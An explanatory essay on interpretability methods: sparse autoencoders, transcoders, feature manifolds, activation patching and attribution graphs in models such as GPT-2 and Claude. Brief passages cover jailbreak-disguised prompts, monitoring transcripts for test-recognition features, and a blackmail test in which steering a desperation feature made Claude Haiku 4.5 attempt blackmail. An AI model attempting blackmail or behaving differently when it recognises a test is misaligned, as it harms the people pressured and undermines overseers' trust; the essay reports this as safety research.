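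*Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which each picture is right. It assumes that the data come from rarely active hidden causes and that neurons can't have negative activations. With enough neurons, the best code gives each cause its own neuron. With too few, the best code spreads the causes across neurons, but a method like a sparse autoencoder can still recover them. The gated neurons in current MLPs can have negative activations, so the proof doesn't directly cover them. Determining which case applies to a real MLP would also require counting its features.

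I find Linsefors's position the most plausible of the three because it explains why lenses and dictionaries find so many directions in the residual stream while transcoders repeatedly recover single neurons. It has had less direct testing than the other two.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Much of the argument over percentages is about definitions. Cammarata measured how many jobs a pole has, Shone and Dunlap measured how many concepts a neuron contributes at one time, and inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a token needs. All three sets of numbers could be correct for the same model. Whether the *Titanic* neuron's steam engines are a second job is also a matter of definition, and so is the choice to count poles. The results also depend on thresholds, namely the 2.9% limit and the focus on strong activations, and different thresholds would give different results without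 either being a mistake.

Other disagreements are factual, such as whether the findings hold on jailbreaks and gibberish and whether the router makes Goodfire's neurons look cleaner. The most important factual question is why a neuron combines the features it does. If a network packs unrelated features together because it has run out of room, many packings should be about equally good, so two copies trained from different random starting weights should make different combinations. If neurons instead expand from one feature to related ones, the copies should often make the same combinations. This comparison would not require anyone to decide how many functions a neuron has.

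Both sides also tend to assume that a feature is a direction, and that a longer vector means more of the feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is added. He also found two vectors that steer towards different tasks but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. He constructed these vectors deliberately, so they don't show that models ordinarily represent concepts this way. But if direction alone doesn't determine meaning, "more features than dimensions" is no longer well defined, and a neuron's output vector may mean different things at different strengths.

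The group inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% estimate. Even if the study confirms the figure, a list of 286,000 correctly labelled neurons for one token of Gemma 3 would not explain how those neurons work together to produce the next token.

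## Learned dictionaries of features

The residual stream has no special coordinates, so researchers need another way to find meaningful directions in it. From 2023 the usual method was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions. Researchers call these directions features, but they disagree about how well the features match the properties that the transformer represents.

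### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector $x$ at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. The SAE then computes

$$z=\text{ReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i z_i\,d_i.$$

The encoder, on the left, produces one number $z_i$ for each feature, and there are usually many times more features than $x$ has dimensions. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each feature's fixed direction $d_i$ by that number and adds up the results. Training adjusts both to minimise

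$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\lVert d_i\rVert\Big].$$

In the pentagon from the toy model of superposition, a vector of two numbers represented five features, and a ReLU with the right weights and bias could recover them. An SAE trained only on these vectors would have to learn the five directions and the bias.

The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction. With this term alone, an SAE with more features than dimensions could reconstruct everything using arbitrary directions. The second term, the sparsity penalty, pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero. Penalizing the number of active features would be more natural, but a small change in the weights usually leaves that number the same, so the penalty would provide no useful gradient for training.

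Penalising the size of the activations has a side effect called shrinkage. If a feature with a direction of length 1 is present at strength $a$, the loss $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ is smallest at $z=a-\lambda/2$, so the SAE's activation is always too low. Newer versions avoid this by changing the sparsity rule. A Top-k SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150, according to Barez and colleagues. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and leaves values above it unchanged.

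Training gives each feature a direction but doesn't identify what the feature represents. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They can test the description by having a model use it to predict the feature's activations on new passages. To steer the model with a feature, they fix the feature's activation $z_i$ at a high value, or at zero, while the model runs.

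### Transcoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. Suppose an SAE trained on an MLP's output has a feature for Arabic script. To find out why that feature is active, a researcher has to trace it back through thousands of neurons, and which neurons matter depends on the text.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output:

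$$\text{MLP}(x)\approx b_{\text{out}}+\sum_i \text{ReLU}(x\cdot r_i+b_i)\,w_i.$$

Each transcoder feature reads one direction $r_i$ and writes another, $w_i$, like a simple neuron. The product $w_j\cdot r_k$ is therefore the virtual weight from feature $j$ to a feature $k$ in a later layer, and it is the same for every text. This makes transcoders much better suited than SAEs to tracing circuits. Cross-layer transcoders extend the idea with features that can write to several later layers. The risk is that a transcoder may compute the right output in a different way from the MLP.

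### The first large dictionaries

The results that made SAEs popular set the pattern for later work. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. An annotator rated interpretability on a scale up to 14, and gave the typical feature 12 and the typical neuron 0.

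One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was most strongly active. The neuron that best matched it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers fixed the feature at its highest observed value and prompted the model with the numbers 1 to 10, the model continued in Arabic script. This test matters because the SAE was trained only on the MLP's activations, not on their effects on the output.

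*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

The bridge feature was named for its strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. The Arabic feature had the same problem, since only 25% of its weakest activations were on Arabic script.

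### What goes wrong

A dictionary never reproduces the activations exactly. In the one-layer model, replacing the MLP's activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 features lost 21% of the MLP's contribution to prediction. The largest dictionary for that model, with 131,072 features, still lost 5.5%. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

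Many features in larger dictionaries never activate, so increasing the dictionary's size does not simply fill the gap. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed at zero on 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many working features, or about 12 million.

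Features also change with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, in a dictionary of 512 features, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. One dictionary had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Such splitting can reveal finer distinctions, but it also means that the number of features for a concept depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

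Absorption is more harmful because it makes a feature inactive on some inputs that its label describes. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short" because a feature specific to that word activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" and "the word short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation is their sum. Two separate features would have a total activation of 2, while one feature pointing along the sum would give the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, reducing the penalty on this token by 29%. Researchers can detect absorption by training a probe for the letter S and looking for words where the probe is active but the feature isn't.

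The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B and differing only in their random seed, shared only 30% of their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. The two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, so neither figure is a general rate.

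The average is misleading because most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower frequency. An SAE built from the most stable features of many runs reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Instability is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features, but less so for someone who relies on a few prominent ones.

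Even a stable feature with a sensible label may not do what the label suggests. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two transcoder features that were both active on the word "green". When researchers suppressed the first, the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass changed from green to red. Suppressing the second did not change this answer. The second feature connected mostly to later features for colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question asked for the code for green.

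The researchers then assembled ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing would average 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when given only the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and 0.355 when also given the features' direct effects on the logits and their connections to later features. The groups were designed to be hard, but the experiment shows that the usual evidence for a feature's label is little help in predicting what steering will do.

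### Google DeepMind's test against simple probes

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could outperform existing methods at a useful task, detecting harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some were disguised with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get round a model's safety training. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and included jailbreaks absent from the training set.

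The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use any direction in the activation, including directions that reflect accidental patterns in the training data. A classifier restricted to a few meaningful SAE features should be less likely to rely on such patterns.

The linear probe instead did better than the SAE features. On the unfamiliar prompts, it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one with probability 0.999. The best single SAE feature did not fit even the training data well. Classifiers using about 20 features did fit it, but they performed distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

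Part of the cause was that the SAE discarded information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower with the SAE adapted to chat. The rest is harder to explain. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple features, or the SAE may have failed to find them.

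One result did favour SAEs, which helped expose a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best detectors was a feature for question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the SAEs contributed to the probes' success. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study across many datasets, found that simpler methods could expose such flaws about as well. It also found that adding SAEs to a set of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve results.

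The DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority as a result, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later described a broader move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. I think the experiment is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a concept we can already define and label. It is much weaker evidence about using them to search for concepts nobody has thought of, since a probe needs labelled examples.

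### Where dictionaries have been useful

The better results of 2025 and 2026 mostly come from that kind of search. Anthropic's researchers start with transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look for features active in them, such as ones for distress or recognising a test. They can then monitor other transcripts for the same features. Outside language, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites work that used SAEs to identify possible biomarkers in a model trained on epigenetic data.

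In the May issue, Anthropic describes a blackmail test on Claude Haiku 4.5, like the one in the J-lens study. The model normally recognised the test and refused. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Of these features, only that one made the model attempt blackmail when used for steering.

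An SAE produces a separate list of active features for every token, which makes its output long to read, and many of the features concern only syntax or wording. The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a simple remedy: average the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and train the SAE on the averages. In one example, a chatbot wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The most active features in an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature in the averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

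A judge model preferred the averaged features to ordinary ones as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten with only 74% accuracy using the averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary features, which often contain words that identify the turn. The study compared two kinds of SAE, so it doesn't show that either is better than asking a language model to read the conversation.

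### Concepts that need more than one direction

SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that each feature is one direction. Some concepts do not fit this picture. In 2024 Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, and the months of the year likewise. If $k$ counts the days from Monday, a simplified version places each day at

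$$\big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big).$$

On a circle, Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is, and moving forward by a fixed number of days is a rotation. A single direction cannot represent this arrangement, because Sunday and Monday would lie at opposite ends.

Bhalla and colleagues looked for such shapes, which they call manifolds, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B by varying one word in otherwise fixed sentences. They again found the circle of days, and also a curved surface for colours, with hue running around a circle. When they moved an activation gradually from the average position of one value to that of another, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. The curves therefore affect the model's output and are not just a product of the plotting method.

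Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku starts new lines in the right places when it continues text with a fixed line width. The model must track the number of characters in the current line and compare it with the width, although it receives tokens and not characters. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the total as a position along a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads then twist such curves to estimate how much space is left.

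The attention equations suggest why a curve is useful here. A head's score is a dot product. If the count and the width were lengths along a single direction, their dot product would be proportional to count times width, which grows with both rather than peaking at a particular gap between them. If they are angles $\theta_c$ and $\theta_w$ on a circle, a QK matrix that rotates one of them by $\delta$ gives a score of $\cos(\theta_w-\theta_c-\delta)$. This score is highest when the gap equals $\delta$, so a head can respond specifically to a line that is nearly full. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the same reasoning applies.

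### What a dictionary does to a curve

An SAE has only straight directions with which to describe a circle. Three evenly spaced directions are enough to reconstruct every point, since any point is a positive combination of its two neighbours. But more directions make the sparsity penalty smaller. For a circle of radius 1 and perfect reconstruction, the average total activation with $n$ evenly spaced directions is $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$:

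| Features on the circle | Average total activation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.006 |

The training objective therefore favors covering the circle with many features that each respond to a short stretch of it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw trained SAEs do this, with small gains up to dozens of features. Gurnee and colleagues likewise found families of features in Claude that each cover a range of character counts. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

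Each such feature can have a correct label, such as "Thursday" or "around 40 characters", that doesn't show the feature is part of a curve. Automated labelling may miss even more. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* uses features whose activation rises and falls with position in the line to show where automatic descriptions fail.

Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE on Llama and found a mixture of features. Among those for years, some responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years, while others represented the decade. The SAEs used many more features than the shapes had dimensions, and the features overlapped.

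This causes a practical problem for steering. If an activation represents Monday and a researcher adds the Thursday direction at equal strength, the result does not represent Thursday. The two directions are 154 degrees apart on the simplified circle, so their sum points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday and has less than half the normal length. To get Thursday, the researcher would also have to remove the Monday direction, or instead rotate the activation around the circle.

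Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that curves explain why different seeds give different dictionaries, since many arrangements of features cover a shape equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues found related evidence. Their unstable features differed between runs but together occupied largely the same part of the activation space. But that part had an effective size of about 60% of the stream's dimensions, far more than a few circles need. A simple circle would also not produce this instability, because if each dictionary has four or more features evenly spaced around the circle, every feature lies within 45 degrees of one in the other dictionary and so passes the 0.7 test. The instability would have to come from shapes with more dimensions, or from groups of ordinary features that an SAE can divide up in several ways.

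Features that belong to one curve need not point in similar directions, so comparing directions does not reveal which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping features using statistics on which ones are active together and which exclude each other. This recovered the groups for colours and temperature and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard the method as a workaround because overlapping features blur the statistics.

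An SAE may also use so many features on a curve that it misses other concepts. Michaud and colleagues treated the SAE as having a fixed number of features to distribute where they reduce the loss most. In one simulation, the most common concept was a curve on which extra features kept reducing the loss slightly, and every other concept needed just one feature. An SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts and used its remaining features on the curve. In other experiments, where the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped adding features early. Which case is closer to a real language model depends on how common the model's rarest concepts are and what shapes its curves have, and researchers have measured neither.

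## Tracing how a model computes one answer

A dictionary lists the features active at one place in a model but doesn't show which of them led to the answer. To explain an answer, researchers have to follow the computation from the prompt to the logits and find the circuit responsible. They either intervene on the model's own heads and layers, or replace the MLPs with sparse features and trace the connections between those features.

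### Activation patching as a procedure

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers. Take "After John and Mary went to the store ..." as the clean prompt, and the version where John is the giver as the changed prompt. A researcher copies one activation from GPT-2 small's run on the clean prompt into its run on the changed prompt and lets the later layers recompute. If $m$ is the gap between the two names' logits ("John" minus "Mary"), the share of the clean answer that the patch restores is

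$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{changed}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{changed}}}.$$

The gap is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the changed one, so a patch that brings it to 0.769 restores half.

A researcher can also copy in the other direction, from the changed run into the clean one, and may get a different result. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "John". Restoring one of them in the changed run brings the answer back, but corrupting one in the clean run has no effect because the other still produces the answer. If both heads are necessary, restoring one has no effect, but corrupting one removes the answer. Patching heads one at a time in a single direction can therefore miss a head that matters.

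### Indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about the milk, a task they called indirect object identification. The model is long out of date, but researchers still test new methods on the circuit they found.

Across sentences from 15 templates, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the task is only about 80%, probably because the correct name's logit there has to be higher than that of every other token in the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues' circuit explains how the model chooses between the two names, which is only part of how it completes the sentence.

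For their changed prompts, they used three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They also refined the method. In path patching, a researcher copies a head's output only along its direct routes to chosen later components, leaving out routes through other heads. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads' queries, keys or values, and so on back towards the prompt. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. In the milk sentence, the groups work as follows:

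| Group | Attends from | Attends to | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "Mary" | Record at "went" that "Mary" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "Mary" | first "Mary" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | second "Mary" | "went" | Provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | "to" | second "Mary" | Bring the signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "Mary" |
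| Name-mover heads | "to" | "John" | Copy "John" into the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | "to" | "John" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | "to" | mostly the names | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The four S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, where patching the residual stream had already shown information moving to the last position.

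Wang and colleagues used the equations for a head to check what each group of heads does. If a name mover copies, its OV matrix should raise the logit of any name it receives. They passed 1,000 names through the name movers' OV matrices, and the input name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads mainly carry the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself. Researchers who later trained sparse autoencoders on the attention layers found that this signal encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

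To measure how much the circuit explains, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name prompts. The logit gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit accounts for 87% of it. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the full circuit's, even though it leaves out heads the model can use. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the gap fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

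They therefore also required that ablating the same heads have similar effects on the circuit and the model. The circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole groups. It failed for sets found by a search for differences, where the circuit's gap and the model's gap differed by up to 3.09. The explanation also leaves out the MLPs, although the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

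The circuit did lead to a prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, mentioning the recipient a second time should confuse it. When a sentence with that second mention was added, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. An extra mention of the giver caused no such errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

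### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, and in 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the process. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and patches one connection between components at a time. It deletes the connection if patching it hardly changes the answer. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 such connections, and each test requires running the model again.

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate all the effects at once. If an activation changes from $a$ to $a'$, then

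$$\Delta m\approx(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

Running the model forwards on each prompt and backwards once gives this estimate for every activation. The estimate can be badly wrong where the model is strongly nonlinear, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions, and the softmax gives the first 99.3% of the attention because its score is 5 higher. If a patch makes the first position's score 5 lower than the second's, its share of the attention falls by 98.7 percentage points, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 6.6. Researchers have built benchmarks to compare circuit-finding methods, but these don't remove this error.

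### Making the computation linear

An attention head or MLP does many unrelated things on different texts, so a circuit made of whole components can be too coarse. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda traced circuits between transcoder features instead. Anthropic researchers Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues extended this approach in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and called the results attribution graphs.

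They used cross-layer transcoders. A feature in layer $k$ reads the residual stream there and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs $y$ of that layer and all later ones:

$$z^{k}=\text{JumpReLU}(x^{k}W^{k}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{k\le\ell}z^{k}\,W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Ordinary transcoders often represent the same concept with a chain of near-identical features in successive layers. A single cross-layer feature can replace the whole chain. In two graphs of the same prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

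Replacing every MLP with these reconstructions gives a full replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best version, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. The errors build up from layer to layer, so the full replacement model is too inaccurate to explain particular answers. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a 2025 trial of the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood, contrasts it with a local replacement model, which adds the reconstruction errors back in. To build a local replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on a single prompt and record every MLP's reconstruction error at every position, all the attention weights, and all the normalisation divisors. They then treat these as constants.

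A transformer has only three kinds of nonlinear step: the softmax that sets the attention weights, the division in normalisation, and the nonlinear function inside the MLPs. The method fixes the attention weights and divisors at their recorded values to turn the first two steps into constants, and it replaces the third with transcoder features. This leaves only addition and matrix multiplication between one feature's output and another's input.

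Take a feature $s$ at position $j$ that writes the vector $d_s$, and a feature $t$ at position $i$, one attention layer later, that reads the direction $r_t$. The weight of the connection between them is

$$w_{s\to t}=\sum_h\frac{a^h_{ij}}{\sigma_j\,\sigma'_i}\,(d_sW^h_{OV})\cdot r_t,$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the divisor on the way into the heads and $\sigma'_i$ the one on the way into the later MLP. Features further apart are connected by the sum over all routes through heads and the residual stream. The input to feature $t$ is then a plain sum, $\sum_s z_s\,w_{s\to t}$, over the earlier features, the token embeddings and the errors. Each term is one edge of the graph.

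For example, suppose $s$ has activation 3 and writes (2, 0), and one head with attention weight 0.5 turns (2, 0) into (0, 2). If $t$ reads the direction (0, 1) and the divisors are 1 and 2, the weight from $s$ to $t$ is 0.5 × 2 / (1 × 2) = 0.5, and the edge is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Doubling the activation of $s$ doubles the edge in the graph. In the original model, it might also change the attention weight and the divisors, so the graph is exact for the recorded run but only approximate for any other.

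This linearity also solves the problem with the gradient shortcut. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) showed that once the attention weights are fixed, one forward and one backward pass give the contributions exactly.

### From a million edges to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, then

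$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

adds up the influence of every node on every other along paths of all lengths. They remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand into what they call supernodes, which are the boxes in the published diagrams.

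The diagram describes the replacement model, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, test it by changing features in the original model. They usually set a group of features to the negative of its normal activation and measure the effect on other groups and on the answer. Some of the agreement between the diagram and the results is automatic, because the method overwrites the MLP outputs in a range of layers, and within that range the direct effects must match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

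### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the link from Dallas to Austin, or it could work out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for outputting a capital to raise the logit of "Austin". A weaker path runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

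When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for outputting a capital barely changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for outputting a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a version of the prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

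The swap is the best evidence here because it changes only the intermediate step and produces a specific answer the researchers could predict. Similar swaps in the J-lens study worked on more than half of its two-step questions, so two-step recall isn't limited to one prompt about Texas.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has parallel paths. One estimates a sum near 92 from the approximate sizes of the numbers. Another uses the last digits. In that path, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates features for a sum ending in 5. Together the paths give 95.

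The algebra explains why the model needs an intermediate feature for the pair of digits. With attention and normalisation fixed, the two numbers $x$ and $y$ contribute separately to the input of a feature at the equals sign, so $h(x,y)=u(x)+v(y)+c$. It follows that

$$h(1,4)+h(2,3)=h(1,3)+h(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need a positive input on both 1+4 and 2+3, but its input would then also be positive on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, neither of which sums to 5. A feature for one particular pair avoids this problem. For example, if a 6 and a 9 each contribute 1 and the constant is −1.5, the feature activates only when both are present. Later features can then combine these pairs into sums.

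Interventions largely confirmed that the two paths are separate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the last-digit path weakened, the approximate-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which ends in the digit one would get from adding 9 to 9. However, suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. Suppressing the approximate-size features did not affect the last-digit path.

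The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that isn't obviously arithmetic. One example was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication, 1995, from the volume number and the journal's starting date. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This shows that the model reuses the feature, which a graph for a single sum could not show. When asked how it had added the numbers, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, but the graph contains no evidence that it used this method.

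The evidence for separate paths is better than the evidence for a table of digit pairs. Anthropic's researchers later wrote in their Transformer Circuits Thread series that transcoders can "shatter" a computation into very small pieces, and gave the addition features as an example. Ameisen and colleagues also cite a study by Kantamneni and Tegmark in which models represent numbers partly by their remainders, which suits a calculation with rotations. The transcoder could be representing a smoother mechanism as many separate digit pairs, as SAEs represent a curve with many features.

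### How often it works, and where it fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Other groups have since applied the method to open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, writing on the website Neuronpedia, describe a library that supports models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses feature circuits to study planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images.

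Each graph covers one prompt, and its features may not appear in the graph for another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The weights between features are the same on every prompt, but many large ones connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Filtering by which features are active together removes many of these connections, but it also hides features that suppress others.

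Reconstruction errors appear in the graph as causes, but they have no explanation. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's error averaged 21.7% even with 235 active features per token. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. A transcoder trained on ordinary text does worst on unusual inputs like this one, which matter most for safety.

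A graph can also be wrong about the steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known circuit of several steps, which the transcoder turned into a sum of one-step circuits. The sparsity penalty can reward this because, when one feature always leads to a second in the next layer, the transcoder can write both outputs from the first and avoid the penalty for activating the second. Since this bias is toward omitting intermediate steps, the Texas step is more credible for having appeared in the graph, and the direct path from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful.

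The graph also depends on the choice of dictionary. For a prompt completed with "red", *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that one transcoder's graph had features resembling three neurons, while another's had features that combined several neurons and were most active only on "red".

### Why the heads attended there

The most serious gap comes from fixing the attention weights. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it does not show why any head attended to that token. The 2021 work on induction heads could explain this in a two-layer model, so the newer method was a step back in this respect.

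Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, went back to the QK matrix. An attention score depends linearly on the vector at each of its two positions. If an SAE writes those vectors as sums of features, the score becomes

$$x_iW_{QK}x_j^{\top}=\sum_{s,t}z_s\,z_t\;d_sW_{QK}d_t^{\top}+\text{terms with constants and errors},$$

where $s$ runs over features at the attending position and $t$ over features at the position it attends to. With 100 active features at each position, one score splits into 10,000 pairs, which the researchers sort by size.

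*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) divides the score more coarsely, splitting each query and key into an average and a token-specific part, which gives four terms. At least without rotary encoding, the two terms that contain the average key add the same amount to every score for a given query, so the softmax cancels them. Of the remaining two, one shows which tokens the head attends to more regardless of the query, and the other shows which queries and keys match.

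Kamath and colleagues also had to identify which heads carried each edge. The number of possible chains of heads between distant transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers. They therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. The drawback is that edges through MLPs are no longer exactly linear.

In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys of 3–10% of the heads, the model predicted generic aunt names. The heads thus matched on a more abstract property than the textbook induction circuit, which matches on a repeated token.

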